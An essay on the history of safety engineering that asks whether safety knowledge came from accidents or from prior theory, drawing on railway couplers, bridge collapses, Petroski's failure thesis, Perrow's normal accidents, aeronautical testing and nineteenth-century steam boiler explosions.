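# Whether safety knowledge in engineering came from accidents or from prior theory

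## What it means to learn safety from an accident

Safety engineering aims to keep machines, structures and industrial plants from killing people or destroying property. Engineers often say it progresses when something fails, investigators find out why, and the next design avoids the fault. The American engineer Henry Petroski generalized this into the thesis that engineering advances through failure. Historians and sociologists of technology give a more divided account. Some accidents revealed a danger that nobody had suspected. Others happened after engineers had described the danger but nobody had acted on it. The builders of some technologies contained the main danger before it hurt anyone.

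Whether safety knowledge comes from accidents or from prior theory matters most in fields where even one accident would be unacceptable. A field that can learn only from disasters has to suffer them to improve, and the designers of nuclear weapons could not rely on learning that way. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, worry that they cannot either, because the worst failure of a very capable system might leave nobody to learn from it.

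### Hazard, mechanism, remedy and adoption

Safety knowledge has three parts: knowing that a hazard exists, how it causes harm (the mechanism) and what prevents the harm (the remedy). Engineers use "hazard" for a state of a system that can lead to a loss, and distinguish it from the loss itself. In *Safety III*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2020) explains why with the example of a chemical plant. A leak of toxic gas kills people only if the wind carries the gas towards them. The designer can control whether the gas escapes, but not the wind or the people, so the escape of gas is the hazard.

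People can have one part of this knowledge without the others. They can also have all three and do nothing, since knowing a remedy and adopting it are different things. Four questions therefore apply to any accident from which a field claims to have learned:

- Had anyone named the hazard before the accident?
- Did anyone understand the mechanism?
- Did anyone know a remedy?
- What made people adopt the remedy?

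In an invented case, a ferry company buys battery-powered boats. The battery maker has warned it that the cells can catch fire, but nobody knows why one pack in several thousand ignites, and no extinguisher on the market puts the fire out. One January a boat burns at its berth. Investigators test the surviving packs in a laboratory, find that charging below freezing damages the cells, and recommend a switch that blocks the charger until the pack is warm. The company fits the switch within a month. The answers to the four questions are that the hazard was known before the fire, the mechanism was not, the remedy was not, and the fire prompted the change. A reporter who writes that the company learned from the fire that batteries burn is wrong, because the company already knew that. It learned the mechanism and the remedy from laboratory work that it could have paid for a year earlier, although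 the cold weather on the day of the fire may have helped the investigators decide where to look.

American railways in the nineteenth century had the opposite problem, because workers kept dying long after a safer method had been demonstrated. Workers coupled cars by stepping between them, and Leveson reports that coupling accidents killed 16,000 of them and crippled 170,000 in the seven years from 1888 to 1894. Managers blamed carelessness, but *Scientific American* wrote in June 1896 that automatic coupling had been demonstrated in practice twenty years earlier. Congress required railways to install it in a law of March 1893, and by the magazine's figures the death rate had already fallen by 35 per cent when the article appeared. For some seventeen years before the law, further deaths can have added little to anyone's knowledge of how to couple a car safely, though they did add political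 pressure. The engineer John Calder, who wrote a book on factory accidents in 1899, had expected market forces to give makers a stronger incentive than the law to guard their machines, but by 1911 he was asking for legislation.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Engineers have five sources of safety knowledge: accidents, near misses, deliberate tests to failure, calculation from theory, and ordinary service. An accident happens to the real machine under real conditions, so the hazard is hard to deny. But it is a poor experiment, because several things go wrong together, evidence may be destroyed, and the people who ran the machine have reasons to blame someone else.

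A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but caused little or no harm. It often involves the same fault as an accident and differs only in luck. The 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Afterward, the US government counted releases at American plants with the same potential for catastrophe and found 17 in 20 years, according to the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal* that the other conditions for a catastrophe were missing: a wind in the wrong direction, people living nearby in houses that let the gas in, and no warning. Engineers can learn a good deal about leaks from 17 near misses, with almost no loss of life, provided that somebody collects the information. Airlines and nuclear operators run schemes for reporting near misses, and Leveson credits those in aviation with getting information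 to engineers before accidents happen.

In a test to failure, engineers load a part on a rig until it breaks, with instruments attached and nobody nearby. They can establish from the test how the part fails, which they can seldom do from wreckage. Applying the result to a machine in use is difficult because the loads, temperatures and workmanship all differ from those on the rig. The sociologist John Downer, who reviews the research on this difficulty, argues in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) that no test can show conclusively how a technology will behave in service, because engineers always have to judge whether the test matched real conditions in the relevant ways.

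Engineers can also use theory to work out hazards before anything has failed. For example, in hazards and operability analysis, a method from the chemical industry of the mid-1960s, they go through a plant item by item, suppose that each one departs from its normal operating conditions, and work out what could cause the departure and what would follow. They can do this before the plant is built, but they can miss any departure that none of them thinks of and any mechanism for which their theory is wrong.

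Ordinary service is the least dramatic source of safety knowledge. A machine runs for years, inspectors find cracks or wear, and operators learn which parts need attention. The record applies to the design that produced it and becomes a weaker guide as the design changes. *Normal Accidents*, an Ohio University course review of Perrow's work, counts 500 reactor-years of nuclear operating experience at the time of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, but fewer than 35 of those years came from reactors as large as the one that failed. Chemical engineers met the same problem after the Second World War. According to Leveson, chemical plants had until then been small and had changed slowly enough for engineers to learn by experience, but afterwards they grew too fast for that.

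### From fly-fix-fly to system safety

Designers in early aviation relied unusually heavily on service experience and accidents to learn about safety. They built an aircraft using the best knowledge they had, and pilots flew it until a problem appeared or it crashed. The designers then fixed the problem and sent the aircraft up again. Engineers called this "fly-fix-fly". The textbook chapter *The History of System Safety* remarks that it worked best with aircraft that flew low and slowly. As the method matured, investigators reconstructed the causes of each crash, and the corrections went into standards, codes and regulations. This made repeat accidents less common but could not prevent the first accident of each kind, and fast military aircraft had many kinds of accident. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died in them. Most of these accidents were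 officially blamed on the pilots.

In the 1950s the Air Force was in such a hurry to deploy the Atlas and Titan ballistic missiles that it built the launch sites, tested the missiles and trained the crews at the same time. It left safety to each designer and manager separately, so problems where one team's work met another's went unnoticed. According to Leveson, four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during tests within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. The missiles had no pilots, so the explosions could not be blamed on pilot error. Fixing the design would have cost so much that the Air Force retired the missiles after less than two years, though they were meant to serve for at least ten.

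System safety grew out of this experience. Its practitioners list hazards while the design is still a concept, because Leveson estimates that engineers make 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related decisions at that stage. They first try to design each hazard out, for instance by replacing a flammable material with a nonflammable one. If that is impossible, they try to make the hazard rarer, then to control it when it occurs, and only as a last resort to limit the damage. They also treat safety as a property of the whole system, since an accident can happen even when every part works as specified. The Defense Department required a system safety programme in all its development contracts from 1966. Its *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) replaced a 1969 military standard. NASA adopted the approach after a fire in 1967 killed three Apollo astronauts on the ground at Cape Kennedy.

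Both organisations thus adopted a method for preventing the first accident after having several. The idea was much older. In 1891 John H. Cooper told the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that it is easy to devise safeguards "after the harm is done", and that the wiser engineer puts them into the original design. On the fourth question, accidents seem to have led organisations to adopt an existing idea in system safety, roughly as deaths led railways to adopt the coupler.

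Leveson goes further, arguing that investigating accidents has always been a small part of safety engineering. Her paper is a polemic against the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, who had described the field as mostly reactive. She relies more on forty years of practice and wide reading in the field's history than on any count of where safety measures came from. Her examples show that engineers worked on prevention early, but not how much of their knowledge came from earlier accidents. She herself writes that many aircraft safety features improved after accidents exposed false assumptions.

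### Foresight failures and normal accidents

The British sociologist Barry Turner asked what people had known before a disaster. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) analysed the public inquiries into three disasters, and he later extended the work to 84 British inquiry reports. He found that an organisation begins with accepted beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions based on them. During what he called the incubation period, which often lasts years, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate without anyone noticing or understanding them. An incident then sets off the disaster and exposes what had accumulated.

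Turner gave mostly ordinary reasons why people fail to notice warnings. Staff hold rigid beliefs about where danger lies, or a lesser problem takes up their attention. They dismiss complaints from outsiders. The people who have the information cannot see its importance, safety rules are out of date, and nobody wants to fear the worst. Turner called a disaster a failure of foresight when warnings were available beforehand but nobody acted on them.

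If Turner is right, a disaster of this kind brings little new knowledge of the hazard, because somebody already had it, but it changes who accepts that knowledge. He thought the inquiry afterwards also plays a part, by turning a confused problem into a clear one that an organisation can absorb. Perrow calls this tidying of the problem a "perverse" barrier to learning, in a passage reprinted in *Barry Turner*, a 2023 retrospective on Turner's work.

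Perrow's own theory, published in *Normal Accidents* (1984), concerns disasters that gave no usable warning because small, ordinary faults combined in a way nobody could foresee. He calls such accidents "normal" because they are bound to happen sooner or later in certain types of system, though they may be very rare. Two properties make a system prone to them. A system is complex, in Perrow's sense, if its parts can affect one another in unexpected ways that operators cannot see or cannot quickly understand. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where everyone can see how each step affects the next. A system is tightly coupled if events follow one another quickly and automatically, with little slack for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since the collapse of one department does not bring down the next. A dam is linear but tightly coupled.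 Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow places them among the systems most at risk.

Perrow's model case is Three Mile Island. A leak of perhaps a cupful of water probably caused a false signal that stopped two pumps in the secondary cooling circuit, which carries heat away from the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had closed the valves in front of them two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were closed. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. The light for that valve showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. By Ohio University's account, all this took thirteen seconds, and coolant kept escaping for 140 minutes. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency water supply, which made matters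 worse, and over half of the core melted. Perrow notes that three of the four failures had happened before and that operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

Downer argues that investigators can learn little from the details of such an accident. Suppose a plant has a billion possible combinations of small faults, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing disaster over some period. If the combinations are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in that period is about 63 per cent. Because each combination is so unlikely, investigators who trace the one responsible have explained an event that was unlikely ever to recur. They also learn little about valves, since everyone already knew that valves stick. They can still draw a general lesson about systems of this type, and Perrow advises abandoning the most dangerous ones, scaling them back, or redesigning them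 to be simpler and slower.

That conclusion is too strong for the separate faults, even if it holds for their combination. Engineers can replace a light that misleads operators, and doing so is worthwhile even if the next accident involves a different fault. The theory also leaves out most accidents, which Perrow considers preventable failures of components. He excludes Bhopal, the Chernobyl reactor explosion, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which he attributes to large, avoidable mistakes. Turner's successor Nick Pidgeon, in the second edition of Turner's book, found complexity and coupling hard to apply and probably not independent. Downer thinks neither Turner nor Perrow accounts for the epistemic accident, in which a well-founded engineering belief turns out to be false.

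### What the accident record leaves out

Accident reports are subject to two opposing biases as evidence on this question. The first is that prevented accidents leave no report. When an engineer calculates that a beam will buckle and thickens it, no commission investigates and historians have no file to find. A count of safety measures by origin will therefore overstate the number that came from accidents and understate the number that came from calculation, testing and routine inspection.

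The same gap can mislead investigators about causes. Perrow observes that if they find conditions A and B at a wrecked plant, they blame A and B, and that nobody examines the plants that had both and never had an accident. If a hundred plants have a worn seal and two explode, the inquiries will find a worn seal at both, and it will look like the cause. But the other 98 also ran with worn seals, so something else, which the inquiries never looked for, must explain why only two exploded.

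Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. After Bhopal, another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, had a similar but smaller release, and hospitals treated about a hundred people. Federal safety inspectors had visited shortly before and declared the plant very safe. After the release they returned, judged the plant an accident waiting to happen, and fined the company. Downer argues that in a normal accident, the warnings investigators pick out afterwards were indistinguishable at the time from the many other irregularities in a working system. Turner also cautioned against using hindsight to judge decision-makers too harshly. If historians count every memo about a fault as a prediction, they will find that nearly all accidents were foreseen. To show a failure of foresight, a warning should at least predate the accident, describe the mechanism that caused the damage, and have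 reached someone who could act on it. It also helps to know how many equally alarming warnings the same people received about things that never happened, but inquiries seldom try to find out.

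## The claim that engineering advances through failure

In 1981 the walkways of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed, and a neighbour asked Henry Petroski, a professor of civil engineering at Duke University, how it could happen. Groce, a computer scientist who reviewed Petroski's books, traces Petroski's lifelong study of failure to that question. Petroski set out his thesis that engineering advances through failure in *To Engineer Is Human* (1985) and supported it with historical cases in *Design Paradigms* (1994). In *To Forgive Design* (2012) he asked why failures keep happening when engineers already understand their causes.

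Theories About Engineering's *Henry Petroski's Interrelationship of Success and Failure* notes that Petroski regarded engineering as a kind of hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a structure of a certain shape and material will carry the loads it meets. A collapse shows that the hypothesis was false, but a structure that has stood for fifty years may still fail under a load it has not yet met. Today in Science History reprints his conclusion from the first book: "we cannot learn enough from successes to go beyond the state of the art".

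Petroski's favourite illustration is the *Titanic*. In *Success Through Failure*, Petroski (2013) imagines that the ship missed the iceberg and kept crossing the Atlantic. Rival companies would have copied her with lighter hulls and fewer lifeboats, until one of them hit an iceberg. Northwestern University (2012) reported a lecture in which he said that every safe crossing would have further confirmed the belief that she was unsinkable. A crossing that meets no ice does not show what ice would do to a hull, but Petroski's point is that owners and designers would have counted it as evidence anyway.

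The example is weaker as evidence that the sinking taught anything new. Petroski writes that it made clear "what should have been obvious", that a ship needs lifeboats for everyone on board. Anyone could have found the shortage beforehand by comparing the number of lifeboat seats with the number of people on board, so on this point the disaster changed shipowners' practice more than their knowledge.

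### Learning from disasters and imagining them

Petroski makes two claims and does not always distinguish them. The stronger one is that engineers learn more from disasters than from anything else. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, he told Faith & Leadership that a plant "doesn't teach much" while running well, and that its weaknesses show only when something overwhelms it. He added that failure offers real lessons because it is unambiguous.

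The weaker claim is that good designers imagine how a structure could fail and prevent it. One chapter of *To Engineer Is Human* is titled "Success is foreseeing failure". In the same interview, Petroski described an engineer who designs a bridge to carry 50,000 pounds and a colleague who asks whether some trucks will weigh more. They correct the mistake on paper, and nobody outside the office hears about it.

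The weaker claim does not require a disaster. Petroski's model engineer, the American John Roebling, falls between the two claims. By the middle of the nineteenth century, wind had wrecked many suspension bridges, and British engineers concluded that such bridges could not carry trains. Roebling studied the failures and decided that a deck should be too heavy for the wind to move easily, stiffened with a truss, and steadied with extra cables. His 1854 bridge across the Niagara Gorge carried trains. He learned from other people's collapses that wind was the main danger, but worked out how to resist it without a collapse of his own.

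### Five collapses about thirty years apart

Petroski took his best-known evidence from two British engineers, Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker. Sibly wrote a doctoral thesis at the University of London in 1977 on predicting structural failures, and he and Walker, his supervisor, published a paper on the subject the same year. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* reports that they examined 143 accidents and found a series of bridge collapses in which a well-established type of design had failed.

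| Collapse | Type of bridge | What brought it down | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England, 1847 | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | Girders twisted and buckled sideways | – |
| Tay, Scotland, 1879 | Truss | Wind, among other causes | 32 |
| Quebec, Canada, 1907 | Cantilever | Members under compression buckled | 28 |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States, 1940 | Suspension | Wind set the deck moving | 33 |
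| Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia, 1970 | Steel box girder | Steel plates buckled | 30 |

The gaps between failures average just under 31 years. Sibly and Walker offered the timing only as "a point for discussion" and gave more attention to the cause. They argued that in the early bridges of each type, some factor had little effect on strength or stability, so engineers left it out of the design method. Engineers then built larger and larger versions, until that factor determined whether the bridge stood. By then they had forgotten the method's assumptions and limits. Sibly and Walker speculated that thirty years might be long enough for a communication gap to open between one generation of engineers and the next. Petroski, who discussed the cycle in his American Scientist column (2004), likewise suggested that major bridge failures come once in a professional generation.

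The suspension bridges built after Roebling show the process. His Brooklyn Bridge, finished in 1883, had all three of his protections against wind. The designers of the Williamsburg Bridge of 1903 left out the steadying cables. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 had a main span of 3,500 feet, almost double the previous record, and no stiffening truss. It stayed still in the wind largely because its deck weighed 31,000 pounds per foot. Leon Moisseiff then designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State for only two lanes. Its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, and its ratio of length to width was 72, more than twice that of the George Washington Bridge. The deck rose and fell in waves for four months. Then it began to twist, and within hours it collapsed in a wind of 42 miles an hour.

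Wind had been destroying suspension bridges since 1818, so engineers knew of the hazard long before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed. They also knew a remedy, which Roebling had used. But they did not understand the mechanism, and when two other new bridges began to undulate in 1939, they disagreed about both the cause and the cure. The collapse led to research into how wind affects long, slender structures, and the builders of the replacement bridge returned to stiffening trusses. Engineers therefore learned from the collapse, but a designer who had followed Roebling's rules would probably have avoided it.

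The record of earlier bridges misled the government inspector who checked the design of the Dee bridge. He disliked its type of girder but passed the bridge in 1846. The historian James Sutherland writes that the inspector virtually admitted passing it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working.

The Tay collapse shows a difficulty with Petroski's view that failure is unambiguous. A collapse proves that some assumption in the design was false, but engineers still have to find out which one. After the bridge fell into the river with a train carrying 75 passengers, a court of inquiry blamed cross-bracing too weak for the gale, and later builders allowed for much stronger winds. More than a century afterwards, researchers enhanced the photographs of the wreck and found many broken lugs, the small parts that held the tie bars. This suggested that passing trains had shaken a loose structure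 until the metal failed from fatigue.

### How well the cycle stands up

Five collapses give only four gaps. If such collapses happened at random, about once every 31 years on average, the chance that a given gap would fall between 28 and 33 years would be about 6 per cent, and the chance that all four would is about one in 75,000. But Sibly and Walker chose the five cases afterwards from 143 accidents, which can be done in more than 460 million ways, so the pattern is less striking than if the cases had been named in advance. They had a criterion other than the date, but applying it requires judging when a design is well established and when its behaviour is new.

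Many other bridges have fallen. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* describes an American database that shows almost twice as many failures in 1993, when the Mississippi and Missouri flooded, as in any other year. The Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio fell in December 1967, killing 46 people. Federal investigators traced the collapse to a crack in one link of a suspension chain (their findings are reprinted in US Deadly Events' *1967 — Dec 15, Silver Bridge Collapse*). The crack had grown over forty years through two corrosion processes that engineers did not know to expect when they designed the bridge in 1927. Because the collapse revealed something new, it is better evidence for Petroski's strong claim than Tacoma Narrows. It is not among the five cases, although it came 27 years after Tacoma Narrows and would have fitted the dates nearly as well as the collapses of 1970.

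In 1993 Petroski used the cycle to predict that a major cable-stayed bridge, in which cables run straight from the towers to the deck, would fail catastrophically around 2000. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reported the prediction at the time. He chose that type because its spans were growing quickly and its cables vibrated in wind and rain for reasons that engineers did not fully understand. But no completed cable-stayed bridge had collapsed by 2004, when he reviewed the forecast, and Brady knew of no such collapse in 2013.

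Petroski instead counted two footbridges, one in Paris and one in London, as fulfilling his forecast. They swayed so much that the authorities closed them in 1999 and 2000. Then a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007. In Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*, he said that 2007 "might still be in the range". He later excluded that collapse because undersized connecting plates had caused it, rather than a new kind of behaviour. If either a swaying footbridge or a highway collapse seven years late could have satisfied the forecast, it was too loose to support the claim of a thirty-year cycle. Petroski acknowledged that nobody had produced a predictive model, and he named 2030 as the next test.

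The footbridges are better evidence for the mechanism that Sibly and Walker proposed. People push slightly sideways as they walk, and designers had ignored this because it had never mattered. On these two bridges, people pushed at close to the rhythm at which the deck naturally swung. Once the deck began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more. Crowds had already made road bridges sway sideways in Auckland in 1975 and San Francisco in 1987, but footbridge designers generally treated these as anomalies. Engineers fitted dampers to the Millennium Bridge in London, and it reopened in February 2002. They had learned about the danger from a near miss, without either bridge collapsing.

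The idea that success makes engineers careless therefore has better support than the thirty-year interval. It also suggests that disasters are an unreliable source of safety knowledge, because their lessons fade. Dickey (2012), in *No Success Like Failure*, recounts an example from *To Forgive Design*. After the Ixtoc I oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 1979, the industry added precautions. Years of successful drilling followed, operators grew lax, and in 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the same gulf.

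### Vincenti and systematic testing

Walter Vincenti spent seventeen years as a research engineer at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the American government's aviation research agency, and later became a historian. His book *What engineers know and how they know it* (1990) traces much of aviation's knowledge to long programmes of careful measurement.

One of his cases is William Durand and Everett Lesley's propeller research at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926. They measured the performance of model propellers in a wind tunnel to give designers data. Because a model may not behave like a full-size propeller, *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* (Durand and Lesley, 1926) checked their models against similar propellers on an aircraft. A later government report by Mixson (1928) gave results for five full-size propellers in flight, four of which varied in regular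 steps of thickness and pitch. All five were less efficient than model tests had indicated, probably because the tips of a full-size propeller move faster. The engineers found this error by measurement, without waiting for an aircraft to perform badly in service.

Another case is handling qualities, meaning how steadily an aircraft flies and how it responds to its controls. Poor handling can cause a crash. Designers wanted numerical targets, but the existing data were inadequate. Gilruth's *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes* (1943) describes how the agency measured many aircraft in flight and compared the measurements with pilots' opinions. The requirements drew on sixteen original aircraft, according to NASA's *Journey in Aeronautical Research*. The research also weakens Petroski's claim that success teaches little, because engineers can learn a great deal from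 a safe flight if the aircraft carries instruments and they question the pilot afterwards.

Tests also corrected theory. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti (2001) recalls his study of supersonic wings between 1946 and 1948. A new theory implied that a triangular wing would have less drag if its thickest part were further forward. His group tested two triangular wings in a wind tunnel at 1.53 times the speed of sound, and the one with its thickest part further forward had more drag. To find out why, they coated the wings with a liquid that dried faster where the air was turbulent. Air flowed smoothly over about three-quarters of the wing with less drag but only a quarter of the other. The theory had left out friction, which was greater where the flow was turbulent.

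These cases count more heavily against Petroski's general claim about engineering than against a claim about safety, because an inefficient propeller wastes fuel but need not kill anyone. The cases also do not show that theory usually comes first. In *What Engineers Know*, an interview in Invention & Technology, Vincenti says it is hard to find cases in which engineers had worked out the theory before the practice. Scientists developed thermodynamics, for example, partly to explain steam engines that already existed. Vincenti emphasises systematic testing as a source of knowledge, with theory and practice each correcting the other.

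### The Britannia Bridge

Vincenti's study of the Britannia Bridge, written with the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, bears directly on safety. In the 1840s the railway from Chester to Holyhead had to cross the Menai Strait in north-west Wales. An arch would have obstructed the masts of naval ships, and British engineers considered suspension bridges too flexible for trains. The railway's chief engineer, Robert Stephenson, proposed running trains through huge wrought-iron tubes with unsupported spans of 450 feet. Nobody had built such a bridge. In April 1845 Stephenson consulted the engineer William Fairbairn, who set out to find by experiment whether the idea would work and what shape the tubes should have.

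Fairbairn loaded model tubes at his works in London until they gave way. The first series had nine round tubes, five oval and ten rectangular, from about 17 to 30 feet long, according to Pole's *Life of Sir William Fairbairn*. A loaded beam sags, which squeezes the top and stretches the bottom. On 6 August 1845 Fairbairn wrote to Stephenson that the top had given way first in almost every test. The thin iron plates were buckling under compression. Vincenti calls such buckling "a new phenomenon" that raised problems nobody had studied.

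Fairbairn first ordered a thicker top, then thought of building it from hollow cells, which would resist crushing better. On 14 October he tested a tube with a corrugated top, and the top and bottom proved nearly equal in strength. The next year he had a 75-foot model built at one-sixth scale and hung weights on it until it failed. His workers cut out the damaged parts, fitted plates of a different strength and tested it again. They did this seven times, and by the middle of July 1846 the engineers had settled the proportions of the real tubes.

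Mathematics contributed less to these results. Fairbairn brought in Eaton Hodgkinson, an authority on the strength of iron beams, to derive formulas for scaling up from the models. Hodgkinson recommended suspension chains to help support the finished tubes. Fairbairn thought the tubes could support themselves, and the builders eventually left out the chains.

Before the bridge carried a train, the engineers had identified the hazard, learned a good deal about the mechanism, and put a remedy into the design without an accident to force them. Stephenson was also responsible for the Dee Bridge, on the same railway and in the same years. He commissioned a long series of tests on the tubes because they were so unusual, but the girders at the Dee were of a familiar type, and they collapsed in 1847. Petroski similarly told Discover that failures tend to occur in standard structures because engineers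 take more care over new ones.

Few engineers copied the tubular bridge, but Vincenti found that builders of cranes and ships used what the tests had revealed about thin-walled structures. Yet buckling brought down the two box-girder bridges of 1970 during construction, killing 4 people at Milford Haven and 35 at West Gate (Firth, *Learning from history*). Slight irregularities in the steel plates and stresses from welding had made them less stable. These effects may have been new to the designers, but engineers had known for 125 years that thin plates under compression could buckle.

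### Whether a broken model counts as a failure

Petroski could claim Fairbairn's tubes as support, since they failed and his own account of how engineers learn includes tests to failure. MIT Technology Review's *The Engineers Multifaceted World*, a review of one of his later books, mentions his example of drinks cans, whose shape engineers refined with machines that tested them to failure under pressure. But if every broken model and every corrected calculation counts as a failure, his thesis becomes very hard to dispute, because nearly any search for the limits of a design involves something going wrong. It also no longer implies that accidents are necessary. Tests to failure therefore support his weaker claim but count against the strong one.

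Part of the strong claim holds, because engineers test for the dangers they can think of. Before the Paris footbridge opened, 150 people danced on it to a beat meant to reveal any tendency to vibrate. The bridge passed, then swayed on its first day in use. No such test could have revealed the slow cracking inside the Silver Bridge. Real use can expose a danger that everyone has overlooked, sometimes through a disaster.

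Some engineers have gone further and argued that society should not want structural failures to end. In a 2006 article for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), Petroski cites the view of Alfred Pugsley, a British authority on suspension bridges, that without any failures designers would become too cautious and waste resources. The Britannia Bridge gives this view some support, since Vincenti says it used more material than it should have despite all the testing.

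## Steam boilers, where explosions came before sound theory

Fairbairn tested his model tubes to failure before any train crossed the Britannia Bridge, but nobody tested high-pressure steam boilers with that kind of care before they went into use. Owners installed them in steamboats and factories from the first years of the nineteenth century, and many exploded. Systematic American experiments on the causes began only in the 1830s.

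The Scottish engineer James Watt, whose steam engines powered much of early British industry, ran them at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have given more power for less fuel, but he opposed it because he expected boilers to explode. After his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon built high-pressure engines. Watt campaigned against them, and Trevithick complained that Watt and his business partner were exaggerating the accidents. Watt was right about the danger, but his warning was easy to dismiss because he made competing low-pressure engines. Leveson tells this history in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, a paper she wrote for software engineers in the early 1990s, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

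Calculating the stress in a sound boiler was easier than knowing the strength of a working one. Steam stretches the wall of a thin cylinder around its circumference, with a stress equal to the pressure times the diameter, divided by twice the wall thickness. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes a typical boiler on the Mississippi and its tributaries as 42 inches across, with walls of quarter-inch wrought iron. At 110 pounds per square inch, the stress in that wall is about 9,200 pounds per square inch. Good wrought iron breaks at roughly 50,000 when it is new and cold, so by this calculation the boiler had a wide margin. But a working boiler had riveted seams, rust, and plates that the fire might have softened, and American builders had no measurements of how much strength was left.

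The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat came in June 1816, when a boiler on the *Washington* burst during a trial run in Ohio. The federal Commissioner of Patents counted 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097, according to Leveson. The historian Louis Hunter later put the deaths at about 3,270. Roughly four in five of the explosions happened on western rivers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

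Most of these boilers exploded at or near a dock. To save time, crews kept the fire burning while the boat stopped for passengers. But the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main shaft, so it stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, and the fire heated metal no longer backed by water. Engineers knew from experience that explosions were linked to low water, but they did not know why. Many had served apprenticeships of only three months. They could also get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

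### Testing the rival theories

Engineers had several explanations for the explosions. One was that water touching red-hot iron split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. This appealed to people who thought the blasts too violent for steam alone. Hot iron does take oxygen from steam and release hydrogen, but the iron keeps the oxygen, so the hydrogen has little to burn with. Another theory was that water entering an overheated boiler flashed into steam at enormous pressure. Steamboat men in the West believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler.

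The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society founded in 1824 to promote the mechanical arts, offered a silver medal in 1827 for a way to make boilers safer, but nobody won it. In February 1830 a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people, and the House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. In May the institute appointed a committee to study the problem, which planned to send out questionnaires because it could not afford experiments. Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper and offered to pay. The scientist Alexander Dallas Bache drew up a list of experiments costing about $1,500, and Ingham approved it. According to *Invention & Technology*, the federal government had never before funded private research.

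Bache's group built a glass boiler 14 inches long, to watch the water, and an iron one three feet long. To test the flashing theory, they injected water into a boiler full of very hot steam. The pressure fell, and fell further the more water they added, because evaporating the water took heat out of the steam. They also concluded that water did not break up into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler. In an abandoned quarry outside the city, they slowly raised the pressure in test boilers until the boilers burst, and found that a slow rise was as dangerous as a sudden one.

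The Institute's researchers also found a fault in the alloy plugs that French law required on steamboats, which were meant to melt and give warning if the boiler grew too hot. Steam pressure could force some of the metals out of the alloy, so that the plug no longer worked as intended. Bache proposed enclosing the alloy in a metal tube, where it would be exposed to the heat but not the pressure. A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, built a machine to measure the strength of iron, copper and steel at high temperatures.

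The Franklin Institute published its first report of experiments for the Treasury Department in 1836 and its report on materials in 1837. The Institute advised builders on materials, valves, gauges and maintenance. It also asked Congress for an inspection system, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules.

Planned experiments costing about $1,500 therefore settled questions that fourteen years of wrecks had left open. That counts against Petroski's strong claim that engineers learn most from disasters, although the *Helen McGregor* explosion helped secure funding for the work. The tests did not explain everything. Much of the violence of a boiler explosion comes from the hot water, which pressure keeps liquid well above its normal boiling point. When the shell tears, the pressure drops and part of the water turns to steam almost at once. Leveson writes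 that engineers did not understand how steam forms in a boiler until well after the middle of the century.

### From the experiments to an effective law

Some of the remedies predated the experiments. In 1817 a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council could not explain why boilers exploded, but it still recommended testing them, much as makers tested gun barrels, and fitting two safety valves, one locked to prevent tampering. The council passed the proposals to the state legislature, which ignored them. That same year, a British parliamentary committee recommended frequent inspections, also without result.

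Congress did not act on the Institute's reports until after another disaster. On 25 April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed at least 150 people. The Senate had already passed a bill, and the House now agreed to a law that required inspections twice a year but gave inspectors no criteria. Local judges appointed the inspectors, whose only income was a $5 fee from the owner of each boat they examined. Langlois and colleagues describe many of the inspections as perfunctory or fraudulent. The law also made an explosion evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

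Opponents of stricter rules argued that owners would protect their own boats. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce summarised their view that no one should suppose owners would neglect anything that made steamboats safer. Owners lost money when a boat blew up, but they saved time every day that a crew kept up steam at the dock, and most trips ended without an explosion.

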